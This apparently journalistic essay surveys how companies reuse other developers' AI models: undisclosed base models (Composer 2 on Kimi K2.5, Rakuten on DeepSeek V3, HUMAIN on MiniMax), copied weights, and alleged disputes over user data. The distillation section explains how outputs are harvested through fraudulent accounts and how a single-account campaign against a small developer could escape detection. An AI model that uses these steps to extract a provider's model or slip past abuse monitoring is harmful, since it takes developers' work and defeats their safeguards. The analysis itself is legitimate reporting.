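A platform can look for re-uploads by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. Two files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common method, are for all practical purposes identical. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash. Civitai's *Model versions* describes a public lookup service that uses a file's hash to identify which model on Civitai it belongs to. SeaArt could in principle run this check on every upload.

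Triskel Data Deterministic AI's *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash* reports that Hugging Face had no public search by file hash, and suggests indexing the files on one's own computer instead. Without such a search, disguised copies are harder to find. In 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, which users had often used to make sexual images without consent. Former users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how its reporter traced them. Two researchers at the University of Zurich supplied a list of deleted models with their hashes. The uploaders had also built a website that made the search much easier, because it matched the old names, links and hashes to the new addresses.

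Hash matching fails as soon as anyone alters the file. Changing a single weight from 0.500 to 0.501 gives an entirely different SHA-256 hash, although the model's pictures would look the same. Storing the weights at lower precision, saving them in another file format or mixing in 1 per cent of another model also changes the hash. None of these requires training, and people lower the precision or change the format for ordinary reasons, so a changed hash is not a sign of bad faith. Finding an altered copy requires comparing the weights themselves.

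A match also doesn't show who made the model. If an imitator uploads a file to SeaArt before its creator does, a simple rule against duplicates would block the creator. SeaArt would need to check the earlier Civitai listing and confirm that the same person controls the Civitai and SeaArt accounts. CB had tried to show this by putting a SeaArt ID on the Civitai profile.

### How leaked weights could reach a commercial service

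A company can end up using leaked weights without handling the leaked file. A hobbyist merges the leak into another model and uploads the result with a permissive licence tag. The company sees the tag, downloads the merge and offers it to customers. The merged file's hash doesn't match any on a list of leaked files, and the uploader may not know what is in it. The tag does not protect the company, because the uploader cannot license rights that belong to somebody else.

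The Hugging Face page for Anything V4 has a button for deploying the model on rented servers, so a business could start using it with little effort. The page lists Stable Diffusion's licence, which permits commercial use with some restrictions. A user called crackedNovelailLEAKmodel alleges that the model contains NovelAI's weights. If that is true, any business that deployed it would be serving the work of Anlatan, NovelAI's developer, to its customers.

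The evidence gets weaker at each step from leak to merge to company product. Anlatan confirmed the leak and the spread of copies. The evidence for the merges is one maker's admission that the leaked weights might be present, plus accusations from anonymous accounts. No public evidence shows that NovelAI's weights passed through a particular merge into a named company's product. This may well have happened, given how freely these models circulate, but proving it would require the company's copy of the weights or a reliable record from every hobbyist in between.

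## Company products built on another developer's weights

Companies also build on weights that other developers have published. These cases are easier to document than those involving leaked weights that several hobbyists have merged into other models. In the best-known cases, the source model came from a well-funded laboratory that had invited people to use it. Critics mostly complain that the company hid the source, not that it lacked permission.

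### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes a code editor with AI assistants that write and change programs. On 19 March 2026 it launched its own coding model, Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor gave prices and benchmark scores in its launch post and attributed the improvement to its first continued pretraining run. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, which Cursor didn't name in the post.

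A developer who goes by Fynn found the name within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn sent the editor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that relays and records traffic between an application and the internet. One outgoing request contained the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part evidently stood for Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model. The letters "rl" stood for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

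Accounts of the discovery differ. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees, who looked into the model themselves. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, says Fynn recognised Kimi's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A matching tokenizer would be weaker evidence than the identifier, because a company can adopt a published tokenizer without using the weights. Cursor's engineers had little reason to put "kimi" in an internal identifier unless the model came from Kimi.

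Cursor confirmed the link within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model.

Moonshot's training of K2.5 took about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2, and Cursor's further training took the rest. But all of Composer 2's weights started as K2.5's, apart from some extra layers that speed up its output. Training an equivalent base itself would have increased Cursor's compute by about a third, assuming it could match Moonshot's efficiency. Cursor would also have needed suitable data and people who knew how to do it.

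The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), published later in March, explains that Cursor chose K2.5 after testing base models on coding knowledge, keeping track of changing information and predicting the text of Cursor's own code. Cursor also considered how efficiently the models ran. K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a dataset that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close imitation of the Cursor editor.

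The report also compares the result with the base:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

How much Cursor added depends on the test. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own working sessions, the kind of work Composer 2 was trained for. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which mostly tests fixing isolated bugs, Composer 2 scores only 0.7 points higher than Moonshot reported for K2.5. Cursor seems to have made the model much better at long, loosely described jobs inside its editor, while much of the skill at routine bug-fixing was already in K2.5.

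### Whether Cursor had to display Kimi's name

In a public post on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fireworks runs models on its own servers for other businesses. The post makes theft very unlikely, but it leaves open whether Cursor was obliged to credit Moonshot visibly.

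K2.5's licence has the same attribution clause as the earlier K2 licence, with the name updated. According to the text a user copied to Hacker News, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface. The clause also covers products that use derivative works, so a company can't avoid it by training the model further.

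Cursor was probably far below the user threshold, since The Decoder cites just over one million daily users. Its revenue was well above the limit. Digital Applied puts Cursor's annual recurring revenue at more than $1 billion in November 2025, or about $83 million a month. The clause covers the revenue of the product that uses the model, which here is the editor, although Cursor could argue that only part of this money came from Composer because the editor also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

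The clause refers to "your" products, and Fireworks's involvement makes it unclear whose products those are. A business that sends requests to a hosted model has a contract with the host, and may never download the weights or agree to their licence. If Fireworks was the only licensee, the name might have to appear on Fireworks's own website, which Cursor's users have no reason to visit.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor's training machines updated the full set of weights, while Fireworks ran copies of the model that attempted the practice tasks. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to shared storage, and Fireworks downloaded them. Cursor therefore had the weights itself and could hardly argue that it was only buying a service from a host.

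Alternatively, Moonshot may have agreed different terms with Fireworks. The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks, and a copyright owner can license the same weights to one customer with a display requirement and to another without it. If those terms waived the label, Cursor did nothing wrong by leaving it out. Moonshot did not mention the clause, the terms of the partnership or its start date in its post.

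The date matters because Moonshot's staff had posted about the discovery and then deleted their posts. In *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, DeepakNess reports speculation that Cursor had paid for a licence only after the story spread. The blogger's own explanation is that the staff did not know about the arrangement with Fireworks, which would be easy to miss if Cursor's contract was with Fireworks and not Moonshot.

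VentureBeat concluded that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. In May, Digital Applied still could not confirm whether Kimi's name appeared in the editor. Cursor clearly reused Kimi without disclosing it, but whether it also breached the licence depends on what Moonshot and Fireworks had agreed.

Cursor was the larger business, though Moonshot isn't a small developer. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) gives Moonshot's valuation as $18 billion, and VentureBeat gives Cursor's as $29.3 billion. Based on the revenue figures, Cursor appears to have been earning roughly ten times as much as Moonshot.

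Journalists have offered two explanations for Cursor's silence. The Decoder suggests that naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor could not build a leading model from scratch. VentureBeat points to investors who valued Cursor as an AI research company, and to customers who might object to a Chinese base model. It also notes that Western developers offered few open-weight models of comparable size. OpenAI's largest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, used 5.1 billion weights per token, about a sixth as many as K2.5. Both explanations are plausible, but neither publication had direct evidence of Cursor's motives.

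When Cursor released its next model in May, its announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, did name K2.5 as the base. The product page, *Composer*, states that 85 per cent of the new model's compute went into Cursor's own training. The starting weights were the same as for Composer 2, so Moonshot's share of the compute fell from about 25 to 15 per cent only because Cursor had trained for longer. A company can therefore make its source look as minor as it likes by adding more training.

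SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). On 1 December, Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that the product had been renamed Grok Build. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division have also been training a much larger model from scratch, which would contain none of Moonshot's weights.

### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

Rakuten, a Japanese internet and retail group, released the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 two days before Cursor launched Composer 2. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said the company had drawn on "the best from the open source community", but did not name a source model. When Rakuten first presented the model in December, its wording was "the best models from the open source community", a slightly clearer hint that it had used existing models. GENIAC, a Japanese government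 programme that supports domestic AI development, paid for part of the training.

Rakuten had published its model's files, and developers looked at the configuration file, which lists the model's dimensions so that other software can load it. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that the file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". The 61 layers and internal width of 7,168 also matched those of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Rakuten's download page lists 671 billion weights, the same number as DeepSeek V3.

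The matching configuration shows that Rakuten used the same architecture as DeepSeek, but it does not prove that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights, because a company could copy the architecture and train from random weights. Kimi K2.5, for instance, uses a form of attention that DeepSeek introduced. But Rakuten had described its work as fine-tuning and had acknowledged using other people's models. After the criticism began, it added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. Together, this evidence makes reuse of the weights by far the most likely explanation. Both models are public, so anyone with enough storage could check by comparing the weights.

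Rakuten's critics also accused it of "license laundering". According to King of Computer Media, Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and released the model under Apache 2.0. The MIT licence allowed Rakuten to use Apache 2.0 for its own changes but required it to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice and licence text.

The exact licence terms depend on which version of DeepSeek V3 Rakuten used, and its announcement and download page don't say. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) covers the March 2025 version, which has an MIT licence. For the original December 2024 version, DeepSeek's code repository links to a separate licence for the weights, the DeepSeek (2023) licence agreement, which has its own conditions.

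Jewitt's audit of open models showed that missing licence files are common, so the omission doesn't prove that Rakuten meant to hide anything. But Rakuten had credited a source model before. Nvidia's catalogue lists the much smaller RakutenAI-7B, released in 2024, as based on Mistral-7B. One Japanese AI researcher asked why Rakuten had been open about that model and vague about this one.

King of Computer Media found no public statement from Rakuten as of 20 March, so the added copyright file is the closest thing to an admission. If the site's account of the missing licence is right, Rakuten breached the licence and then at least partly corrected the breach. Rakuten also left DeepSeek out of the press release, which is undisclosed reuse but not a breach, because the MIT licence doesn't require companies to name their sources in publicity.

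Readers of the announcement also couldn't tell how much Rakuten had improved the model. King of Computer Media notes that Rakuten published a comparison with models of 120 billion and 32 billion weights. The natural comparison would have been with DeepSeek V3. Cursor's technical report compared Composer 2 with its base, so readers can see what Cursor contributed. It seems reasonable to ask for the same comparison from Rakuten's project, which had public funding.

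### HUMAIN M3 and MiniMax M3

A similar dispute followed in September 2026, when HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up, released a model called HUMAIN M3 and described it as "100% Saudi". Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* ("Chinese models, global base", 2026) reports that commenters quickly became suspicious. The Chinese company MiniMax had recently released MiniMax M3, and both models had 428 billion weights, with 23 billion active per token. Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the Saudi model, then confirmed that HUMAIN had developed it from MiniMax M3.

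HUMAIN had trained the model further on its own data, so some of the work was Saudi. A year earlier it had released ALLaM 34B, a smaller model that it said it had trained from scratch with more than 120 AI specialists. It probably changed approach because fine-tuning an existing model is cheaper and easier. Huxiu puts the cost of training a large model from scratch at tens of millions of dollars, while free software from Chinese developers can start a fine-tuning run with a single command.

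The confirmation establishes that the weights came from MiniMax. The case fits undisclosed reuse, unless HUMAIN breached conditions in MiniMax's licence. MiniMax had been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January, so this was again a dispute between two substantial organisations.

Huxiu argues that Chinese developers accept such reuse because they would rather have their models become the standard than collect licence fees. On that view, a developer like MiniMax doesn't lose a sale when HUMAIN takes its weights, but it misses out on the recognition it expected in return, at least until someone notices the source.

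### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

An older case involved students instead of a company but produced better technical evidence. In May 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and presented it as a very cheap rival to the best commercial systems. Other developers noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, with some names changed. The Chinese start-up ModelBest had made that model with researchers at Tsinghua University.

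The resemblance left some room for doubt. Both models used Meta's Llama 3 to handle language, so they were bound to have a lot in common, and a developer can copy code without copying weights. The MiniCPM team then found that Llama3-V, like its own model, could read characters from bamboo slips, the narrow strips on which people in ancient China wrote before they had paper. The team had scanned and labelled these characters itself, and had not published the data or advertised that its model could read them.

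This was strong evidence that the students had copied the weights, because copying would have given their model the skill whether or not they knew about it. They could not have trained on the MiniCPM team's private data, and Llama 3 could not have supplied the skill. Distillation was possible in principle, but the students would have had to show MiniCPM a great many pictures of ancient characters to copy an ability they had no reason to suspect it had.

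The MiniCPM team also found that the two models made many of the same mistakes, which is often stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. If two unrelated models each misread 20 characters out of 100 and their errors are independent, they will both misread about four characters. The true number would be somewhat higher because some characters are harder than others. But there are many ways to misread a character, so unrelated models would seldom keep giving the same wrong answer.

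Two of the students apologised, and the team withdrew the model. The students had published a copy of MiniCPM under a new name without crediting its developers, which probably breached its licence. They didn't breach secrecy, because the weights were available for download. The students had fewer resources than the start-up that made MiniCPM.

### Whether large companies use small developers' weights

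There is no well-known case of a large company building a product on a hobbyist's weights. Even in the disputed accusations against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Upstage's Solar Open, the alleged sources are large AI developers. Such reuse may be rare, or it may go undetected.

Developers of the largest language models have little reason to take a smaller model's weights without permission. A small model helps little in training a very large one, and laboratories such as Moonshot and DeepSeek give away much stronger starting points. Many hobbyists' models are themselves fine-tuned or merged from those releases, so a company can usually use the original and avoid the risk that a merge contains leaked weights.

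Other cases may also well have gone undetected, because the known ones came to light mainly through carelessness. Cursor left a name in its traffic that revealed the source model, and HUMAIN kept both the "M3" in its source's name and the model's exact size. Outsiders would find much less evidence if a company renamed the model and kept the weights on its own servers.

People also recognised these models because the sources were famous. Many developers know the dimensions of DeepSeek V3. A hobbyist's fine-tuned version of Llama has the same dimensions as thousands of others, so a configuration file would point only to Meta. Even an unusual ability, such as reading bamboo slips, would help only if the hobbyist had access to the company's model and thought to test for it. Fynn's post about Cursor drew 2.6 million views, which put pressure on the company to answer, whereas a complaint about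 an obscure model would be much easier to ignore.

The balance between these explanations probably differs by type of model. Rarity is the more convincing explanation for leading language models. But a company could save real work by reusing image styles, small specialist models and other components that hobbyists make well, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

| Derived model | Source model and relative size | How the link came to light | What the user admitted | Category |
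|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V (2024) | MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5; a student team used a start-up's model | Matching code and structure, then the bamboo-slip test | Two students apologised, and the team withdrew the model | Probable breach of licence |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 (March 2026) | DeepSeek V3; a large retail group used an AI laboratory's model | Published configuration file | Added DeepSeek's copyright notice, but had made no statement by 20 March | Breach of licence if the original notice was missing; undisclosed reuse in its publicity |
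| Composer 2 (March 2026) | Kimi K2.5; Cursor had roughly ten times Moonshot's revenue | Identifier in network traffic | Named the base, gave its share of the compute and called the omission a mistake | Undisclosed reuse; possible breach of licence |
| HUMAIN M3 (September 2026) | MiniMax M3; a state-backed company used a listed company's model | Matching name and number of weights | Confirmed the base after questions from the public | Undisclosed reuse, if MiniMax's licence allowed the use |

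## Taking a model's knowledge through its outputs or its users' inputs

A small model's weights are of little use to a company that trains very large ones, partly because the sizes don't match. Distillation avoids this problem because the new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so a company could use it to learn from a hobbyist's specialist model. A company can also gain knowledge from its users' inputs, if a small developer types unpublished work into its chatbot and the company learns from it.

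### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. The procedure has three steps:

1. Send the teacher a large number of queries on the subjects the student should learn.
2. Record the answers and discard the bad ones.
3. Train the student until it gives similar answers to the same queries.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. The student learns most from each query if its developer can see all of the teacher's probabilities. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

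KL = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The developer adds up the divergence for every position in every answer. Suppose the teacher gives "elm" a probability of 0.7, "oak" 0.2 and "ash" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.085. If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.023, and it would reach zero only if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly.

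Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can read these probabilities directly. A hosted chatbot usually returns only the text, so the developer uses a simpler formula:

loss = −Σ log S(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t. This is ordinary training on text, except that a model wrote the text. If the teacher wrote "oak", the student's loss at that position would be −log 0.3, or about 1.2, and training would make "oak" more likely. A single sample can mislead, since "oak" was only the teacher's second choice. Over many samples, "elm" comes up seven times in ten, and the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's. On average, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Both formulas therefore have the same best solution, but the simpler one needs more queries to reach it.

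The student's weights can be unrelated to the teacher's, so comparing weights does not help detect distillation, though it can expose fine-tuning or upcycling.

### A small cost example

Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens for queries and $15 per million for answers. A developer sends 50,000 queries of 200 tokens each and gets back answers of 800 tokens each:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
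|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10 million | $3 | $30 |
| Answers | 40 million | $15 | $600 |
| Total | 50 million | | $630 |

The model-generated examples cost about 1.3 cents each, compared with at least 50 cents for one written by a person. Training a student model with 7 billion weights on them would take a few hours on one data-centre chip.

The cost is even lower if the teacher is an open-weight model that the developer can run privately. At 1,000 tokens per second on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, generating the 40 million tokens of answers would take about 11 hours and cost about $22. The teacher's maker would receive nothing and have no record of the use.

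### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese laboratories

OpenAI had been complaining about large-scale distillation since early 2025, but most of the public figures on it come from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

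Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

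Anthropic accused Alibaba next, in a letter dated 10 June. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, then made new allegations against seven laboratories and gave counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
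|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly collected such conversations by setting up a reselling service through a shell company.

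At the prices in the example above, 151 million exchanges would cost about $1.9 million. The actual cost could be very different, because programming tasks can involve much longer texts and Anthropic says such campaigns often use stolen payment cards. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected. Other companies had Claude grade their models' work or write practice tasks.

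### The replies and the public evidence

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, or to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later.

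In September several US agencies backed the accusations in a joint statement (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of a double standard. Anthropic also describes distillation as a legitimate method and says that large laboratories routinely distil their own models. It objects to the use of false accounts to distil someone else's models, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

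Anthropic has published counts, descriptions of the campaigns and a few sample prompts, but not the account records or request logs, so outsiders cannot check who sent the requests. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post used the allegations to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Still, the allegations are detailed, and Anthropic says it shared evidence with other companies and the authorities, who could contradict it. At least some of these laboratories probably used Claude heavily.

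It is less clear how much Claude contributed to their models. Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into three versions of Qwen, but only Alibaba could show how much of the training data came from Claude. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when US officials made a similar claim about Kimi K3 in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some credited the model's technical innovations. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

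If Anthropic's account is right, the companies broke its terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Whether the outputs were also trade secrets is a separate legal question.

### If the teacher belongs to a small developer

The accusers here are among the world's richest AI companies. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team, software that looks for suspicious patterns, and contacts at other companies who can compare notes, while a small developer typically has none of these.

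In an invented example, two people sell access to a model that reads handwritten Norwegian parish registers, at 2 cents a page. A larger company pays them $400 to transcribe 20,000 scanned pages over three months and trains its own model on the transcriptions. It sends about 220 pages a day, as an archive might. Anthropic found its cases partly by spotting huge numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts. That method would not work here, because the company needs only one account and every legitimate customer also sends parish registers.

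The small number of queries is realistic for a narrow skill. Even for broad abilities such as programming, Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected. In the parish-register example, each page also yields a labelled example like those the two developers had to produce by hand. The larger company could therefore acquire much of the value of their private dataset without seeing it.

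Logs might help the developers later, but many small services delete them to save money or protect customers' privacy. If the developers had published the weights instead, they would have no logs. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 would also allow the company to train on the outputs, so the training would be undisclosed reuse and not a breach.

One advantage of a specialist model is that its mistakes may be unusual. If it consistently misreads one priest's abbreviation for "widow" and a competitor's model makes the same mistake, that would be good evidence of copying, as with the bamboo slips. But the specialist model's developers would have to rule out an indirect route, since a customer might have posted transcriptions online and the competitor's web scraper might have collected them.

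None of the accusations above is about distilling a small developer's model, and no such case is well known. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the companies that publish such accusations are the ones that can afford to investigate. Large companies may have little need to distil small models if their own general models can already do the same work. The risk is probably greatest for a small model trained on data that nobody else has.

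### What a provider can do with its users' inputs

The distillation dispute involves small developers as users, even if their own models were not distilled. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It says that DeepSeek did the same with some requests, while Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and later ran them through Claude to make training data. Some of the conversations contained internal code, passwords and company plans. If these allegations are right, people who thought they were giving private material to one AI company were also giving it to Anthropic.

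A provider could learn from such material by having an employee read it, by letting a research system look it up while working on a problem, or by adding it to the training data for a later model, with or without the user's name attached. A promise that rules out one of these doesn't necessarily rule out the others. Two disputes in September 2026 depended on this distinction. In both, the academics who complained had used a company's AI tool for unpublished research, so their position was much like that of a small developer.

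### Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI

Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on whether a smooth fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 15 August they found a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of blowup in the harder Navier–Stokes equations, also with a smooth outside force. This solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions.

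Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and Scientific American reports that he thought the prompts were private. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else who was using an outside force in this way, and because OpenAI had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours. He says he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on his Codex sessions and got no answer. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone, but he called for an independent investigation.

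OpenAI confirmed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that rumours had prompted its effort, but said that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It also described how the agents could have come to use an outside force without Buckmaster's drafts. The official problem comes in four versions, two of which involve such a force, and OpenAI gave all four to its agents. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the mathematicians who developed the approach Buckmaster was using.

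The results also differ. OpenAI's agents found a blowup in the Euler equations without an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had needed one. This difference makes direct copying of the Euler proof unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a more general influence, since a model could learn a technique from one proof and use it in another.

It is harder to establish whether the pair's work was used in training. OpenAI called it unlikely, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. In another statement, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system in any way. The two statements are compatible if older prompts could have entered the training data. In that case, the August breakthrough could not have reached the model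 through Codex, but some of the pair's earlier work might have. The dates alone don't show whether their work was used, because OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and was still training it while the agents worked.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the facts that would help establish where the proof came from: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI handled authorship in private calls, but that doesn't affect the question of the proof's origin.

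Only the rumour is known to have reached OpenAI. The rumour was valuable because it suggested that a problem people had failed to solve for decades could now be solved. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that such rumours could now set off a huge AI effort before the original researchers had finished, and that people might stop sharing promising ideas as a result. But acting on a rumour doesn't breach a contract, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI took the pair's drafts.

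### The Copenhagen biologists and Anthropic

Two weeks later Anthropic faced a similar complaint. The company said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a pattern of repeats beside an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern differs from CRISPR, which was first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA and is now the basis of a gene-editing method.

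Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, according to Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on the enzymes involved at the University of Copenhagen (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the company suggested.

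Anthropic denied using the conversations, saying that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre stopped using Claude anyway.

The company's scientific paper gives some support to its account. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the agents' session records show Claude noticing the repeats while examining the DNA itself. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But the records cover only the search itself, and Anthropic's scientists had already chosen to search among reverse transcriptases, the family of enzymes that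 contained the find. These enzymes were an ordinary choice because they copy RNA into DNA and biotechnology depends on them.

Independent discovery is quite plausible. The enzyme was already known, and the agents found the pattern in existing databases, so two groups examining the same sequences could notice the same repeats. No public evidence shows that anything passed from Mestre's conversations to Anthropic's biologists. The agents' session records could strengthen the company's case if outside biologists examined them in full, but the records would not show what was in Claude's training data.

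### What the data terms promise, and why outsiders can't check

Many providers reserve the right to train on consumers' conversations, often with a setting to turn this off, but promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Google's AI Studio, for example, has different rules for free and paid use. The Next Web notes that protection varies by product and plan. Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster had used Codex as an individual or under an enterprise agreement. A university researcher or hobbyist might easily have both a consumer and a business account and paste the same draft into each.

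De-identification removes names, email addresses and similar details. This protects a person who asks about an illness, but does little for someone who shares a valuable proof. If OpenAI removed Buckmaster's name from a draft, the mathematics would still be there. The same applies to a small developer's code or training examples.

A company can promise not to train on conversations and still have staff read them. Anthropic describes in some detail what individual users were doing when their requests reached Claude, including a Chinese company's employee who was analysing plans for an AI programme. Its staff were investigating misuse rather than doing research, and they were on a different team from the biologists. Users have to trust the company to keep those teams separate.

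An outsider can't confirm any of this because the evidence is on the provider's computers. Confirming it would require the account settings at the time, the records of which employees and programs opened the data, and the full list of what went into training. It is sometimes possible to test a model for traces of a draft, but Buckmaster could not use the internal model with which OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

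## Datasets from volunteers and small firms in corporate training

A company's use of public datasets is easier to trace than its use of private conversations. The datasets' makers usually describe what is in them, companies have sometimes named them in research papers, and lawsuits have uncovered emails and download records. The best-documented example is Books3, a volunteer's collection of pirated books.

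### Books3 and The Pile

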